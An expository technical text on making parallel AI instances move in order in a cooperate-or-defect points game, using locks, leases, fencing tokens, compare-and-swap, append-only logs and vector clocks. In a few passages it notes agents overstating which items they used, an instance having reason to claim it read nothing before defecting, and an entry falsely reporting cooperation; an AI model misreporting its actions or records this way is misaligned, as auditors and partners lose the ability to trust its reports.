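A *lock* lets one party at a time use a record. Peterson's algorithm is a lock made from plain reads and writes, but operators more often use a lock service or a database with stronger operations. Kleppmann (2016) likens acquiring a lock to compare-and-swap in *How to do distributed locking*, and Herlihy ranks compare-and-swap among the strongest operations. Locks and compare-and-swap can both make two instances move one after the other, but only if they cover the right steps.

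### How long to hold a lock

Suppose each instance locks the record only while writing. A reads the empty record at second 0, and B does the same at second 4. A takes the lock at second 20, writes "cooperate" and releases it. B takes the lock at second 23 and writes "defect". Each instance has chosen its move without seeing the other's, just as it would have without a lock. The lock stops the two writes from overlapping, but they were already three seconds apart. The problem arose because both instances read the record before either wrote to it.

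Each instance should instead take the lock before reading and keep it until it has written its move. A takes the lock at second 0, finds the record empty, writes "cooperate" at second 20 and releases the lock at second 21. B requests the lock at second 4, waits until second 21, and then reads "cooperate" before choosing its move. The game is now sequential, as with Peterson's algorithm. If an instance finds the record empty while holding the lock, the blind-pair probability, q, is 0.

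The lock has to cover everything the choice depends on. If each instance locks only its own cell, both can still read before either writes. A must also make its move before releasing the lock. If A has written "cooperate" but not yet given up the point, B is reading an announcement rather than a move.

A lock makes instances wait for one another. Ten instances that each hold it for 20 seconds need 200 seconds in total, however many computers they run on.

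### When the lock expires

To spare B an endless wait if A crashes, most lock services let a lock expire after a set time, which makes it a *lease*. Kleppmann considers a time limit always a good idea for this reason, but it lets the blind pair back in. Suppose a lease lasts 30 seconds and A thinks for 45:

| Second | Event | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A takes the lease and reads the record | empty |
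| 30 | A's lease expires, and B takes the lease and reads the record | empty |
| 45 | A cooperates and adds its entry | "A: cooperate" |
| 50 | B defects and adds its entry | "A: cooperate, B: defect" |

The lock service worked correctly, since only one instance held the lease at any moment. But A continued as if it still held the lease, and B chose without rereading the record.

In Kleppmann's version, a program takes a lease and then pauses while the computer clears unused memory, so the lease can run out before the program writes. Such pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes, and the database HBase once had this bug. A slow network can also delay a write until after the lease runs out. In one incident at GitHub, data packets arrived about 90 seconds late. A language model's ordinary reasoning can take longer than the lease lasts, even without an unusual pause.

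A could check its lease just before writing. That would catch the problem at second 45, but Kleppmann points out that a pause can also fall between the check and the write. A longer lease makes the failure rarer, but B then waits longer if A crashes. A supervising program could also renew the lease while the model is thinking. Slow reasoning would then do no harm, though a stall in the supervising program still could.

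How much this matters depends on the purpose of the lock. Kleppmann separates locks that save effort, where a failure means repeating some work, from locks that protect correctness, where a failure might corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose. A causal reasoner in the points game can tolerate more lock failures than a system that needs the second kind of lock. If a lease fails for one pair in a hundred, q is about 0.02, and with a reciprocity rate, r, of 0.9, the reasoner should cooperate whenever q is below 0.44. An operator who needs a guarantee will want a stronger mechanism than a lease.

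Taking the lock on several servers doesn't remove the dependence on timing. Kleppmann's essay is about Redlock, an algorithm that grants a lock to a client that obtains it on a majority of servers, typically at least three of five. Suppose client 1 obtains it on three of the five. The clock on one of those three jumps forward, so the lock there expires early, and client 2 obtains it on that server and the remaining two. Both clients have now obtained the lock on a majority. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redlock, objected that Kleppmann had left out the algorithm's last step, a check of how much time has passed. Kleppmann accepted this but replied that a delay can still come after that check, and that the algorithm still relies on accurate clocks.

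### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that the lock service increases each time it grants the lock. The client sends its token with every write, and the store rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has processed. In his example, client 1 gets token 33 and pauses until its lease expires. Client 2 then gets token 34 and writes. When client 1 resumes and tries to write with token 33, the store rejects the write.

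Each new holder of the lock has to get a higher token than the last. If tokens were random, the store would have no way to determine whether a token it hadn't seen before came from the newest holder or from an earlier one that had paused before its first write.

If A has token 33 and B has token 34 in the timeline above, the store accepts both writes, although neither instance had information about the other's move. It accepts A's write at second 45 because it has not yet received token 34, and B's at second 50 because 34 is higher than 33. If B had written at second 40, the store would have rejected A's write. A reader described this sequence in the comments on the essay, and Kleppmann agreed that it looked risky and thought that its safety would depend on the kind of write.

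For the dilemma, the store should check tokens on reads as well as writes. B then presents token 34 when it reads the record at second 30, and the store refuses any lower token after that. A's write at second 45 fails, so A has to take the lock again and read B's move before choosing. B becomes the first mover, although A started 30 seconds earlier. The essay recommends fencing tokens for all accesses made under a lock, which would include reads, but its worked example checks only writes.

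Another commenter proposed dropping the lock. With each write, the writer would specify which version of the record it had read, and the store would accept the write only if that version was still current. Kleppmann called this viable and said a lock may be more than is needed if the only aim is to manage writes to a store.

### Writing only if the record is still empty

That proposal is a form of compare-and-swap. In the dilemma, each instance asks the store to write its move only if the record is still empty.

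A reads the empty record at second 0 and B reads it at second 4. At second 20, A's request succeeds and the record holds "A: cooperate". B's request to write "defect" arrives at second 23 and fails because the record is no longer empty. A supervising program discards that move, shows B the new entry and asks it to choose again. At second 42, B asks the store to add its second choice if the record still holds only A's entry, and the request succeeds.

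Both instances drafted a move at the same time, each without knowing the other's. But only A's draft took effect, and B's eventual move is a reply to it. Two drafts can't both take effect, because the record is no longer empty after the first one does. So q is 0 for any move that takes effect on an empty record.

While choosing, an instance doesn't know whether its write will succeed, but a causal reasoner can ignore this uncertainty. The program discards the choice if the write fails, so the choice matters only if the write succeeds, in which case the other instance will read it. Cooperating is then worth 2r − 1 points more than defecting, whatever the race probability, p, so the reasoner no longer has to defect when an orchestrator starts both copies at once.

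An evidential reasoner also treats its draft as a sign of what its copy is drafting. Suppose two such reasoners never reciprocate but are certain to draft alike. If they overlap and A drafts "cooperate", so does B. Half the time A's write gets in first, B reads it and defects, and A earns −1. The other half, B's write gets in first, and A defects in reply and earns +2. A's average is 0.5, compared with 0 if both draft "defect". After allowing for the chance that B hasn't started yet, A should draft "cooperate" if p is above 1/2. With a lock, the same reasoners would defect at every p, because B drafts nothing until A has moved.

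When the instances collide, B finishes at about the same time with compare-and-swap as with a lock. Under a lock B spends the first stretch waiting, while under compare-and-swap it spends that time on reasoning that the program then discards. Compare-and-swap helps in other cases, because an instance with no competition never waits to acquire a lock, and one that crashes before writing leaves nothing locked.

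It is unclear which reciprocity rate, r, to use. An instance whose write failed has already reasoned its way to a choice, and that reasoning is still in its context when it reads "cooperate". It may be more inclined to keep its point than an instance that read the entry before thinking. An operator should either measure r for instances whose write failed or restart them with a clean context.

### How compare-and-swap can fail

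Compare-and-swap controls which entries the store accepts, but not what an instance does elsewhere or how it arrived at the entry it submits. A blind pair can still get through in four ways.

**The loser carries out its prepared move anyway.** B's write fails at second 23, but B still keeps its point because it had planned to. This is more likely if the error message reads like a technical fault. Yang and colleagues describe the choice between a bare instruction to retry, which is simple, and details of the conflict, which let an agent adapt but require a more capable model. Here the message should contain A's entry.

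**A retry loop resubmits the old choice.** Programmers usually put compare-and-swap in a loop that reads the current value, computes a new one and tries to write it, starting again if the write fails. This works for a counter, since the program adds 1 to whatever value it finds. But suppose B's model picks "defect" before the loop begins, and the loop only adds that word to the latest version of the record. If A writes first and B's first attempt fails, B's second attempt succeeds and the record reads "A: cooperate, B: defect", as if B had seen A's move and exploited it. The store can't detect this, because B's program did read the latest version. To prevent it, the program has to call the model inside the loop.

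**The agents act before they write.** Suppose A gives up its point through a payment tool at second 18 and B refuses the same payment at second 19, before either tries to write. The store can reject B's entry at second 23, but if the chance to pay has passed, B's refusal stands. Writing first helps, but if A crashes between the write and the payment, the record shows a move that A never made. The safest arrangement is to make the entry itself the move and have a separate program transfer points according to the record.

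**Someone resets the record.** A writes "cooperate" at second 20, and a clean-up program sets the record back to "empty" at second 22. B's request at second 23 succeeds because the record is empty, as B expected. Comparing version numbers would detect the change. If the empty record is version 0, A's write makes it version 1 and the reset makes it version 2, so a request that depends on version 0 fails. When B looks again, it finds an empty record at version 2, so it can tell that something has happened but not what A's move was.

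### Three methods on the same tasks

Lyu and colleagues tested three ways to coordinate agents: locking, a method related to compare-and-swap, and a method of their own. They used the ten pairs of conflicting tasks that uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of the time, and compared each method with running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed relative to one at a time | Main trouble |
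|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | 87% of trials failed |
| Locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 times | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| Notify and repair | 1.4 times | an agent misjudged a notice in 5% of trials |

The locking method was *two-phase locking*, in which an agent takes a shared lock on an item before reading it, takes an exclusive lock before writing to it, and keeps every lock until its task is finished. Several agents can hold a shared lock at once, but an agent can get an exclusive lock only when no other agent holds any lock on the item. In the dilemma, A and B would both take the shared lock, read "empty" and think. Each would then ask for the exclusive lock and wait for the other to release its shared lock. In the experiment, a detector broke such deadlocks by picking one agent, reversing its writes, clearing its context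 and restarting it.

If each instance takes a plain exclusive lock on a record before its first read, the two can't deadlock over that record, because neither has a lock to upgrade. The rate of 0.81 deadlocks is therefore not an argument against this kind of lock. The instances would take turns, which is no faster than running them one at a time.

Abort and retry, which database engineers call optimistic concurrency control, extends compare-and-swap to everything an agent has read. If another agent changes any of that data, the system may cancel the reader's work and make the reader start over. Language model agents read so widely that they lose work to changes irrelevant to their tasks. This method used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as running the agents one after another, and 2.33 times as many on the worst pair. A shared record with one short entry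 per instance should cause far fewer needless aborts.

Notify and repair uses the launch ranking and one-way notices that stopped two agents from endlessly recalculating x and y. An agent that receives a notice decides whether the change affects its plan and, if it does, redoes only the steps that depended on the old value. Notify and repair used about 1.15 times as many tokens as running the agents in turn.

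In the Kubernetes case, in which agent B copied a faulty image into a new canary, locking and abort-and-retry both took longer than running the agents one at a time, which took 50.2 seconds. With locking, the agents deadlocked at about second 16, B lost its first attempt and spent about 21 seconds suspended, and the run took 53.1 seconds. With abort-and-retry, B discarded about 32 seconds of work and the run took 63.7 seconds. With notify-and-repair, B learned of A's fix at second 15.7 and corrected the canary's image with one command, and the run took 32.8 seconds. All three methods left the canary with the right image.

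The researchers tested their own method against their own versions of its rivals, with one model, on tasks they had designed to cause conflicts. The ranking of the three is still believable, because waiting and starting over are both wasteful when each attempt has many steps and most of them are still usable after a conflict. The method's advantage would shrink in the dilemma, where each agent makes one short choice and has hardly anything to salvage.

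### Does a repaired move count as a second move?

Notify and repair lets an instance change an action it has already taken, so it isn't obvious which of its choices is the move. Suppose the system ranks A ahead of B. B finds the record empty at second 4 and writes "defect" at second 10. A reads the record at second 12. Because B ranks later, the system gives A the version without B's entry, which is empty. A writes "cooperate" at second 20. B receives a notice and changes its entry to "cooperate" at second 26.

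If B's first entry neither reached A nor had any lasting effect, it was a draft, like the losing draft under compare-and-swap. In that case, B moves second, at second 26, and knows A's move when it chooses. A moves first and gains 2r − 1 by cooperating. A also can't cheat by switching to "defect" after B has replied, because any later change by A sends B another notice, even if B had already finished.

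Without the filtered read, B could write "cooperate" at second 10 to encourage A, then change to "defect" once A had given up its point. B's first entry would be what game theory calls cheap talk. The filter covers only what A reads through the system's own tools, so A might still learn of the provisional move if it could see B's balance of points some other way.

Some acts can't be undone, such as sending an email outside the organisation or making a payment. Lyu and colleagues have the developer mark the tools that do these things in advance, and the system won't run a marked tool for an agent until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. B then waits for A, much as it would with a lock. If the developer forgets to mark the payment tool, B's blind payment at second 10 stands even if B later changes its decision, and repairing the entry would only make the record wrong.

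B also has to reconsider properly, because the notice leaves B to judge whether its plan still holds and B may keep its original entry. The notice removes B's reason to defect if B defected only because nobody had moved yet, but not if B meant to defect anyway. An observer who sees that B kept "defect" can't tell whether B refused deliberately or misread the notice. Suppose B would otherwise always reciprocate, but misjudges the notice 5% of the time, as in the experiments, and then leaves "defect" in place. Then r is effectively 0.95, and A's gain from cooperating falls from 1 point to 0.9, which is a small loss compared with that from a blind pair.

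### Agent systems that use these mechanisms

Developers have built both mechanisms into working agent systems, mostly to divide up work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, 2026) describes how 16 Claude instances wrote a compiler together. An instance claimed a task by writing a text file to a folder called current_tasks in git, a system that tracks versions of files. If two instances tried to claim the same task, git's synchronisation forced the second to pick another. Instances claimed tasks before starting them, so one that lost a claim had no work to undo. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, which use the mkdir command for the same purpose, any atomic claim will do if each agent also has its own copy of the files.

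These claims protected only the names of tasks. When the instances moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, effectively one giant task, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler, GCC, build a random selection of the kernel's files in each test, so that different instances ran into different bugs. A claim puts two moves in order only if it covers what the instances are competing for.

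Anthropic's coding product has a similar feature. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that several Claude instances can work from one task list, with a file lock to prevent two of them from claiming the same task. The lock doesn't protect the work itself. The documentation warns that two instances editing the same file will overwrite each other's changes, and advises giving each instance a different set of files. The feature is experimental and off by default.

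The task list could also put moves in order. A task can depend on another, and no instance can claim it until the other is complete. If an operator made B's choice depend on A's, B could not start until A had marked its choice as done. But Anthropic reports that teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which leaves the dependent task blocked, just as a lock that is never released blocks whatever is waiting for it.

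Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried having its agents manage locks themselves, then abandoned the approach. The agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, which each was supposed to lock before claiming a task. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held locks too long or never released them, tried to take locks they already had, and sometimes updated the file without taking the lock at all. Even when the locking worked, twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents didn't understand what holding the lock meant, and that more prompting didn't help.

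This suggests that a program, rather than the model, should take and release the lock. In the dilemma, one tool could lock the record and return its contents, and the tool that submits a move could also release the lock. The model then couldn't forget or skip a step. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that agents that manage locks themselves need to be far more sophisticated than agents in a system that enforces the rules for them.

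Cursor then switched to optimistic writes, which fail if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but the agents were still confused and still avoided difficult tasks. The eventual design drops most of the coordination between equals. Planner agents hand out tasks, and each worker completes its task on its own copy of the code without communicating with other workers. This design suits software development, where a planner can sort out the results afterwards, but two workers in a dilemma would each have to move without knowing the other's choice.

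Conditional writes seem to be less common in the memory stores that agents share. Khan describes Letta, Zep, Mem0 and similar products as assuming a single writer for each item and offering no transactions across agents. That description is a little too broad for Letta, whose targeted edit is a kind of conditional write. On the web, the HTTP standard has since 1999 let a client make a request conditional on a resource still being the version it last retrieved.

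Khan's S-Bus applies the same principle to agents' shared state. An agent whose write is rejected must read the state again and generate a new answer, which is the kind of retry the dilemma requires. Khan tested S-Bus and two ordinary databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, under heavy contention. The three systems rejected 427,308 of 472,750 attempted writes, or about 90%, and none let a conflicting write corrupt the record. This is strong evidence that the check works, but it also shows how much work agents can have to repeat when many of them try to write to the same item.

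Khan's study is weaker evidence that agents take each other's entries into account once they have read them. In 180 further runs, Khan had several agents write to one shared text. The finished text contradicted itself in every run with the checks on, compared with 85.6% of runs with them off. Khan attributes this to the checks preserving every agent's contribution, including the ones that disagreed. An instance in the dilemma could likewise lose the race, read the other's "cooperate" as instructed, and still submit its original choice.

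## Does an append-only log put the moves in order?

Instances can add entries in order to an append-only log but can't change or remove them, so they can't overwrite each other's moves and no updates are lost. In the usual interface, described in *AgileLog* (2026), a client can append a record, which the log orders and stores, or read the record at a given position. In *LogAct* (2026), a system that builds AI agents around such a log, an append also returns the new entry's position, and a client can check where the log ends.

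Both papers describe logs that are *linearizable*, meaning each operation seems to take effect at a single instant between its start and its finish. Once A's append has finished, any read that starts later finds A's entry. This prevents races caused by lagging copies, but not those caused by check-then-act.

### Order without observation

Suppose A reads the empty log at second 0 and B reads it at second 4. A appends "cooperate" at second 20 and gets position 1. B appends "defect" at second 23 and gets position 2. Every later reader will agree that A's entry came first, but B chose without seeing it, so B's move is not a reply. If A's append had taken four seconds longer, the positions would be reversed, even though each instance would have chosen with the same information.

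Having a single program do all the writing doesn't prevent simultaneous moves. In *L3M* (2026), each agent has a log to which only one component, the sequencer, can append. If two instances sent their moves to a sequencer like this, it would put the moves in a clear order, but both instances might have chosen before either move arrived.

### Three rules for the same log

Whether the log makes the game sequential depends on which entries count as moves. In the example, suppose B reciprocates once it has read "cooperate" and can append its reply at second 42.

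| Rule | Log at second 42 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry counts | 1. A: cooperate; 2. B: defect | A −1, B +2 |
| Only the first entry counts, and the other author must read it and reply | 1. A: cooperate; 2. B: defect (void); 3. B: cooperate | A +1, B +1 |
| The log accepts an append only at the position its author expects | 1. A: cooperate; 2. B: cooperate | A +1, B +1 |

If every entry counts, the log is no better than two separate cells. The log keeps both moves, but each was made without seeing the other, and the race probability, p, is unchanged.

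If only the first entry counts, B's "defect" does not count and can be replaced. When the append returns position 2, B's program reads entry 1 and calls the model again for a reply. In Herlihy's terms, this rule solves consensus for any number of instances, because all of them can read entry 1. If they could learn only their own positions, the log would be no stronger than fetch-and-add, which solves consensus for only two instances. For A, cooperating is worth 2r − 1 points more than defecting, as under compare-and-swap.

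The void draft stays in the log, and A might hold it against B in a later round. *LogAct* gives each entry a type and lets a client read only the types it has permission for, so an operator could hide drafts from the other instance. The same feature could help implement Nishihara's design, in which players learn only of defections. But the operator would also have to hide the log's length, because an instance that finds one entry and no defection can infer that the other has cooperated.

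Under the third rule, B asks to append at position 1, and the log rejects the request because A's entry is already there. This works like compare-and-swap, with the advantage that a log never gets shorter, so nobody can reset it to "empty" between B's read and B's write.

The third rule is awkward if the instances also use the log for other things, because any new entry takes the expected position. If other agents add notes at random, one every 10 seconds on average, an instance that takes 20 seconds to choose has about a 14% chance of finding its position still free. Khan measured a similar problem when agents competed to write to one item. With four agents, 68% of attempts failed. By Khan's formula, an agent would need eight attempts for a 95% chance of success, or 22 if there were 16 agents. Giving each pair of instances its own log avoids the problem, because B can then lose its place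 at most once.

### What "happened before" means

The difference between coming later and having seen the earlier move goes back to Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. He defines *happened before* without using clocks. One event happened before another if at least one of these holds:

- Both belong to the same process, and the first comes earlier in it.
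- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

One event happened before another if the first could have affected the second. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other.

With a log, A's append is like sending a message, and B's read of that entry is like receiving it. If B sees A's move before choosing, a chain runs from A's choice to A's append, to B's read, to B's choice. In the example, B read the log 16 seconds before A appended to it, so that chain is broken, and no chain runs the other way either. The two choices are therefore concurrent, and they would still be concurrent if B had waited an hour before acting on its old read. Lamport makes the same point about two processes in a diagram, where one can know at most what the other was planning to do until a message arrives.

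Lamport also shows how to number all the events in a system so that an event always has a lower number than any event it could have affected. A lower number doesn't prove that one event could have affected another, because concurrent events get numbers too. The same events can be numbered in several ways, and only the "happened before" relation is fixed. Likewise, a log entry always comes after the entries its author had read, but it can also come after entries its author had never seen.

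Timestamps don't solve the problem, however accurate they are. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña, 2026) shows that one operation can finish before another starts without any information passing between them, and that two operations can exchange information even though they overlap in time. Suppose A's append takes effect at second 20 but A's tool call doesn't return until second 22. B can read the entry at second 21 and reply to it while A's call is still running.

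The same paper proves that a monitor can't recover the time order perfectly if it can place its records only around the start and end of each operation. The monitor must either miss some real cases where one operation finished before another started, or report some false ones. This matters less for the dilemma because an auditor needs to know how information flowed, not the order in time. Rodríguez and colleagues note that an existing tool, the *vector clock*, recovers that flow exactly.

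A vector clock keeps one count for each party. If each instance counts only moves, A's move carries the pair (1, 0), meaning one move by A and none by B. If B moves without having read A's entry, its move carries (0, 1). Each pair is larger than the other in one place, so the moves are concurrent. If B reads A's entry first, its move carries (1, 1), which is at least as large as (1, 0) in both places, so B's move came after A's in Lamport's sense. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses this method to monitor language model agents, and every message between the agents carries its sender's vector clock.

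### Entries that state how far their author had read

When all the instances use one log, a single number per entry can replace a vector clock. Each entry records its author's *read position*, the last position the author had read when it chose its move. Entry 2 can be an answer to entry 1 only if entry 2's read position is at least 1. Otherwise the two are concurrent.

An auditor can use this to sort every pair of moves. Suppose four instances leave these entries, each meant for all the others:

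| Position | Entry | Read position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: cooperate | 0 |
| 2 | B: defect | 0 |
| 3 | C: cooperate | 1 |
| 4 | D: cooperate | 3 |

The read positions show that two of the six pairs were blind, A with B and B with C, although the log positions alone suggest that the later author in every pair was replying to the earlier one. C had seen A's move but not B's, so its cooperation is no evidence of how it treats defectors.

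Sorting the moves also corrects the estimated reciprocity rate. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the auditor could set aside the 40 blind pairs and find the true r of 0.4 instead of 0.6. If every entry counts as a move, the operator can estimate p directly from the share of blind pairs.

A read position, the length of the log when an agent reads it, is a fairly natural addition to agent memory. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) argued in March that nobody had formally defined when one agent's writes should become visible to others, or in what order. In June, Khan proposed a formal model in which every operation records its read position. The log's length serves as a clock, and anyone can check what an agent could have known when it began to generate its answer.

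The number must describe the read the agent based its choice on, which may not be the latest one if the agent is following an old plan. To cover that case, Chen and colleagues built PlanFence, a system that attaches to each stored plan the exact versions of the inputs behind it. Before an important action, PlanFence compares those versions with the current ones. If they differ, it allows one new plan and blocks the action if that plan also fails. PlanFence completed all 30 of their live workflows correctly.

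The program that serves the log should record what it has sent to each instance, which is safer than letting the instances report their own read positions. An instance that read "cooperate" and then defected would have a reason to claim it had read nothing, since a blind defection looks better to a partner in later rounds.

### A server that logs every read

Khan's S-Bus does this for agents that fetch shared items over HTTP. For each agent, the server keeps an append-only list of the items the agent has fetched and the version of each, so the agent doesn't have to declare what it has read. When the agent tries to write, the server compares the list with the current versions and rejects the write if any other item on the list has changed.

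This would catch the blind pair in separate cells that snapshot isolation lets through. A and B each read the other's empty cell. A writes first, which gives A's cell a new version. When B tries to write, the server rejects the write because B's list still holds the old version of A's cell, so B has to read A's move.

In Khan's data-pipeline experiment, the check cut the share of writes that were based on outdated views from 92% (590 of 639) to zero. The zero follows from the design, since the server refuses any write that fails the check. The 92% is more informative because it measures how often the check was needed in that set-up. Each run had about 15 rejections for 16 accepted writes. Khan did not measure whether the resulting designs were any better.

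The log of reads also has gaps. In Khan's test on coding tasks, only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared items came with a fetch in the same step. This figure overstates the gap, because agents often mention an item from context several steps after fetching it. If an agent fetches an item at step 5 and mentions it at step 12, the server still has the version from step 5 and can check it. Over a whole session, the log covered 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used.

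Agents overstate what they use, though. A language model judged 32% of their claims of use false, and a human judged 49% false. Khan therefore lowers the coverage of genuine use to under 70%, but this correction seems too large. If the list covers nearly every item the agents claimed, it also covers nearly every genuine one among them. Coverage is uncertain mainly because we don't know how often agents use something without saying so.

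The check covers only version numbers, not the model's reasoning, and this is a more serious limit for the dilemma. In one experiment, Khan had an agent stop fetching after its fifth step and work from the text as it stood at the start. Its writes still carried the current version number, so the server could not detect the problem. In another, a program detected when an agent mentioned an item it had not fetched, and fetched the item again. This brought the list up to date, but the program did not prompt the model for a new answer. In all 20 trials, the final state was as corrupt as with no check.

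S-Bus can also do harm when agents all write to one text, as in the runs where the check raised the share of self-contradictory texts from 85.6% to 100%. One text could set the same share of a portfolio at 65% and then at 60%. A log that counts every entry has the same weakness, since keeping two conflicting entries doesn't settle which one applies. The increase is uncertain because a language model judged the texts, and Khan has not compared its judgments on this question with a human's.

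Khan is the sole author of the S-Bus preprint and tested his own system, but a separate test by Chen and colleagues supports the basic check. It caught all 30 conflicts once the researchers supplied the right versions. S-Bus relies on agents not to forge the versions they report. Khan plans to add signed requests, but the current system is meant for agents that the operator trusts.

### Delivered but not used

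Even a perfect log of reads shows only what the server sent. The agent's program may receive an entry and never pass it to the model. *L3M* deliberately keeps some of its own records, such as counts of the tokens used in each turn, in the log but out of the model's context. An auditor can therefore trust a verdict of "blind" more than a verdict of "sequential". If the log was B's only source and the server never sent entry 1, B could not have known A's move, whereas B may have ignored an entry that the server did send.

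Chen and colleagues likewise leave open whether a model used a record, and treat that as a separate question from which version it received. A's gain from cooperating depends on whether B uses the record. If B sometimes cooperates after reading "defect", that gain is 2(r − s) − 1 instead of 2r − 1, where s is the chance that B cooperates after reading "defect". If B ignores entries, r and s are equal, so A loses a full point by cooperating first.

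Estimating r and s by comparing the logged replies to "cooperate" with the replies to "defect" can go badly wrong when the agents are copies of one model. Suppose that the wording of the task makes every copy cooperate on half of all tasks and defect on the other half, and that every copy ignores the log. The auditor will find that every "cooperate" entry is followed by cooperation and every "defect" entry by defection. The copies will look like perfect reciprocators, although B would still have cooperated on any of the cooperative tasks if A had defected.

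A better test is to take the context from which B chose, change entry 1 from "cooperate" to "defect", and run the model again. Because models sample their output, the operator needs many runs of each version. If B cooperates equally often in both versions, the entry reached B's context but had no effect on its move.

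## Does a record that can be rewritten count as an observed move?

Locks, conditional writes and logs can ensure that B reads A's entry before choosing. But most shared files and memory stores let an instance change an entry after another instance has read it, and some entries are inaccurate from the start. B may therefore read A's entry before choosing and still respond to a move that A never makes.

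### Three things an entry can be

An entry in the record can itself be the move, but it isn't final until the record closes. Suppose a program transfers points at second 60 based on what the record holds then. A writes "cooperate" at second 20, B reads that and writes "cooperate" at second 42, and A changes its entry to "defect" at second 59. A gets 2 points and B loses 1. Although A wrote first, it had the second mover's position because it made its final choice after reading B's.

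If both instances can rewrite their entries until the record closes, each has a reason to write last. Both might read the record at second 48 and rewrite their entries at second 58, too late for either to respond to the other's change. Their final choices are then simultaneous, even though they have been reading each other's entries for almost a minute. Closing the record at a fixed time therefore only moves the race to the last few seconds.

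An entry can also report an act done elsewhere, such as a payment through a separate tool. The act may be final even if the report can still change. The report can also be early (A writes "cooperate" and crashes before paying), false (A writes "cooperate" and keeps its point) or altered (a clean-up program changes it before B reads it). If B always copies the recorded move, and a defector gets away with writing "cooperate" with probability f, defecting earns 2f points on average and honest cooperation earns 1. A causal reasoner should therefore defect if lying works more than half the time.

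Finally, an entry can be a statement of intent, which is cheap talk. The word "cooperate" looks the same in all three cases, so B can't tell from the text alone which kind it is reading.

### Can a choice commit anyone if it can be changed?

On the strict view, only an irrevocable choice is a move. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with the requirement that a useful commitment be irreversible and reliably communicated to the rival. This fits the game tree, where a player who has taken a branch cannot go back. On this view, A had made no move at second 20 in the example above.

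Few choices are strictly irreversible, and players still respond to the ones that aren't. Caruana and Einav (2005), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, also object that the usual model assumes which player commits first. Boeing and Airbus both invested in a very large passenger jet, and Boeing later backed out. The two firms were probably similarly able to commit, so an assumed order of moves would not explain which one stayed. A better explanation, which Caruana and Einav take from earlier work, is that the new jet would have competed most closely with Boeing's own 747.

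Their alternative is a graded view, on which a revisable choice commits a player to the extent that changing it is costly. In their model, players announce actions before a deadline and can change them as often as they like. Each change has a price, which rises until nobody would pay it. Caruana and Einav say that this price makes the announcements credible "rather than cheap talk". One of their examples is a firm deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already holds (the incumbent's payoff comes first):

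| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent fights** | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| **Incumbent doesn't fight** | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Suppose a change at time t costs t. An entrant facing a fight would pay up to 10 to get out. An incumbent facing an entrant would pay up to 5 to start a fight, because driving the entrant out raises its payoff from 5 to 10. If the entrant announces entry before time 5, the incumbent will fight and the entrant will leave. After time 5, switching to entry costs more than the 3 it would bring. So the entrant stays out from the start, and the incumbent gets 12 without fighting. The result is the same whichever firm announces first, and it does not occur in any game where each firm moves only once, in either order.

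The same reasoning can lead two causal reasoners to cooperate even if neither has any disposition to reciprocate. Suppose an instance loses points each time it changes the record, this penalty grows over time, and both instances see every change promptly. Suppose also that a lone cooperator in the points game loses 1.5 points instead of 1, and that both instances have announced "cooperate". An instance would gain 1 point by switching to "defect", so it won't switch if the penalty is more than 1. The other instance would accept a penalty of up to 1.5 to switch as well and avoid being exploited. Neither instance switches, because the other would respond to any switch made while the penalty was low enough to be tempting.

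In the original points game, both limits are 1. The instance with the last chance to switch before the charge reaches 1 can defect without the other being able to respond, and since both can foresee this, both defect from the start. A response also takes time. If the charge rises by 0.1 points every 10 seconds, it takes 50 seconds to go from 1 to 1.5, which is long enough for a model that needs 10 seconds to respond. If it rises ten times as fast, it takes only 5 seconds, and the other instance may be unable to respond.

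A penalty for revising a choice deters a selfish agent only if it exceeds the gain from switching, so it is a little misleading to say that a choice commits in proportion to the penalty. Suppose B has already replied "cooperate" and can't change its entry, but A can still change its own and would gain 1 point by doing so. A penalty of 0.9 points does nothing to stop a selfish A, while a penalty of 1.1 stops it completely. The penalty has a gradual effect only if B is unsure how strongly A is tempted.

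The effect of partial commitment depends on the game. *The 1.5th Mover Advantage* (Henkel, 2002) studies choices that are only partly binding, such as announced price changes. When the players' choices are strategic complements, meaning each player wants to do more of something when the other does more, a player can profit by taking a role between first and second mover. In the points game, a selfish player's best reply to either move is to defect, so the choices are not strategic complements.

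In *A continuum of commitment* (2014), the first player chooses how much it will have to pay to change its announced action. Both players may do better if that payment is wasted than if any of it goes to the second player. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022), a leader first restricts itself to some of its actions, then both players choose at the same time. With only two moves, the only useful one for A to rule out is defecting. If A could give anywhere from 0 to 10 points, a record might bind it to give at least 3 and leave the exact amount open.

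A player can also be committed by running out of chances to revise. In *Revision Games*, Kamada and Kandori (2020) study players who prepare actions, watch each other, and get chances to revise at random times before a deadline. They show that cooperation is possible and give the exact conditions for it. One application is to orders placed before a stock exchange opens.

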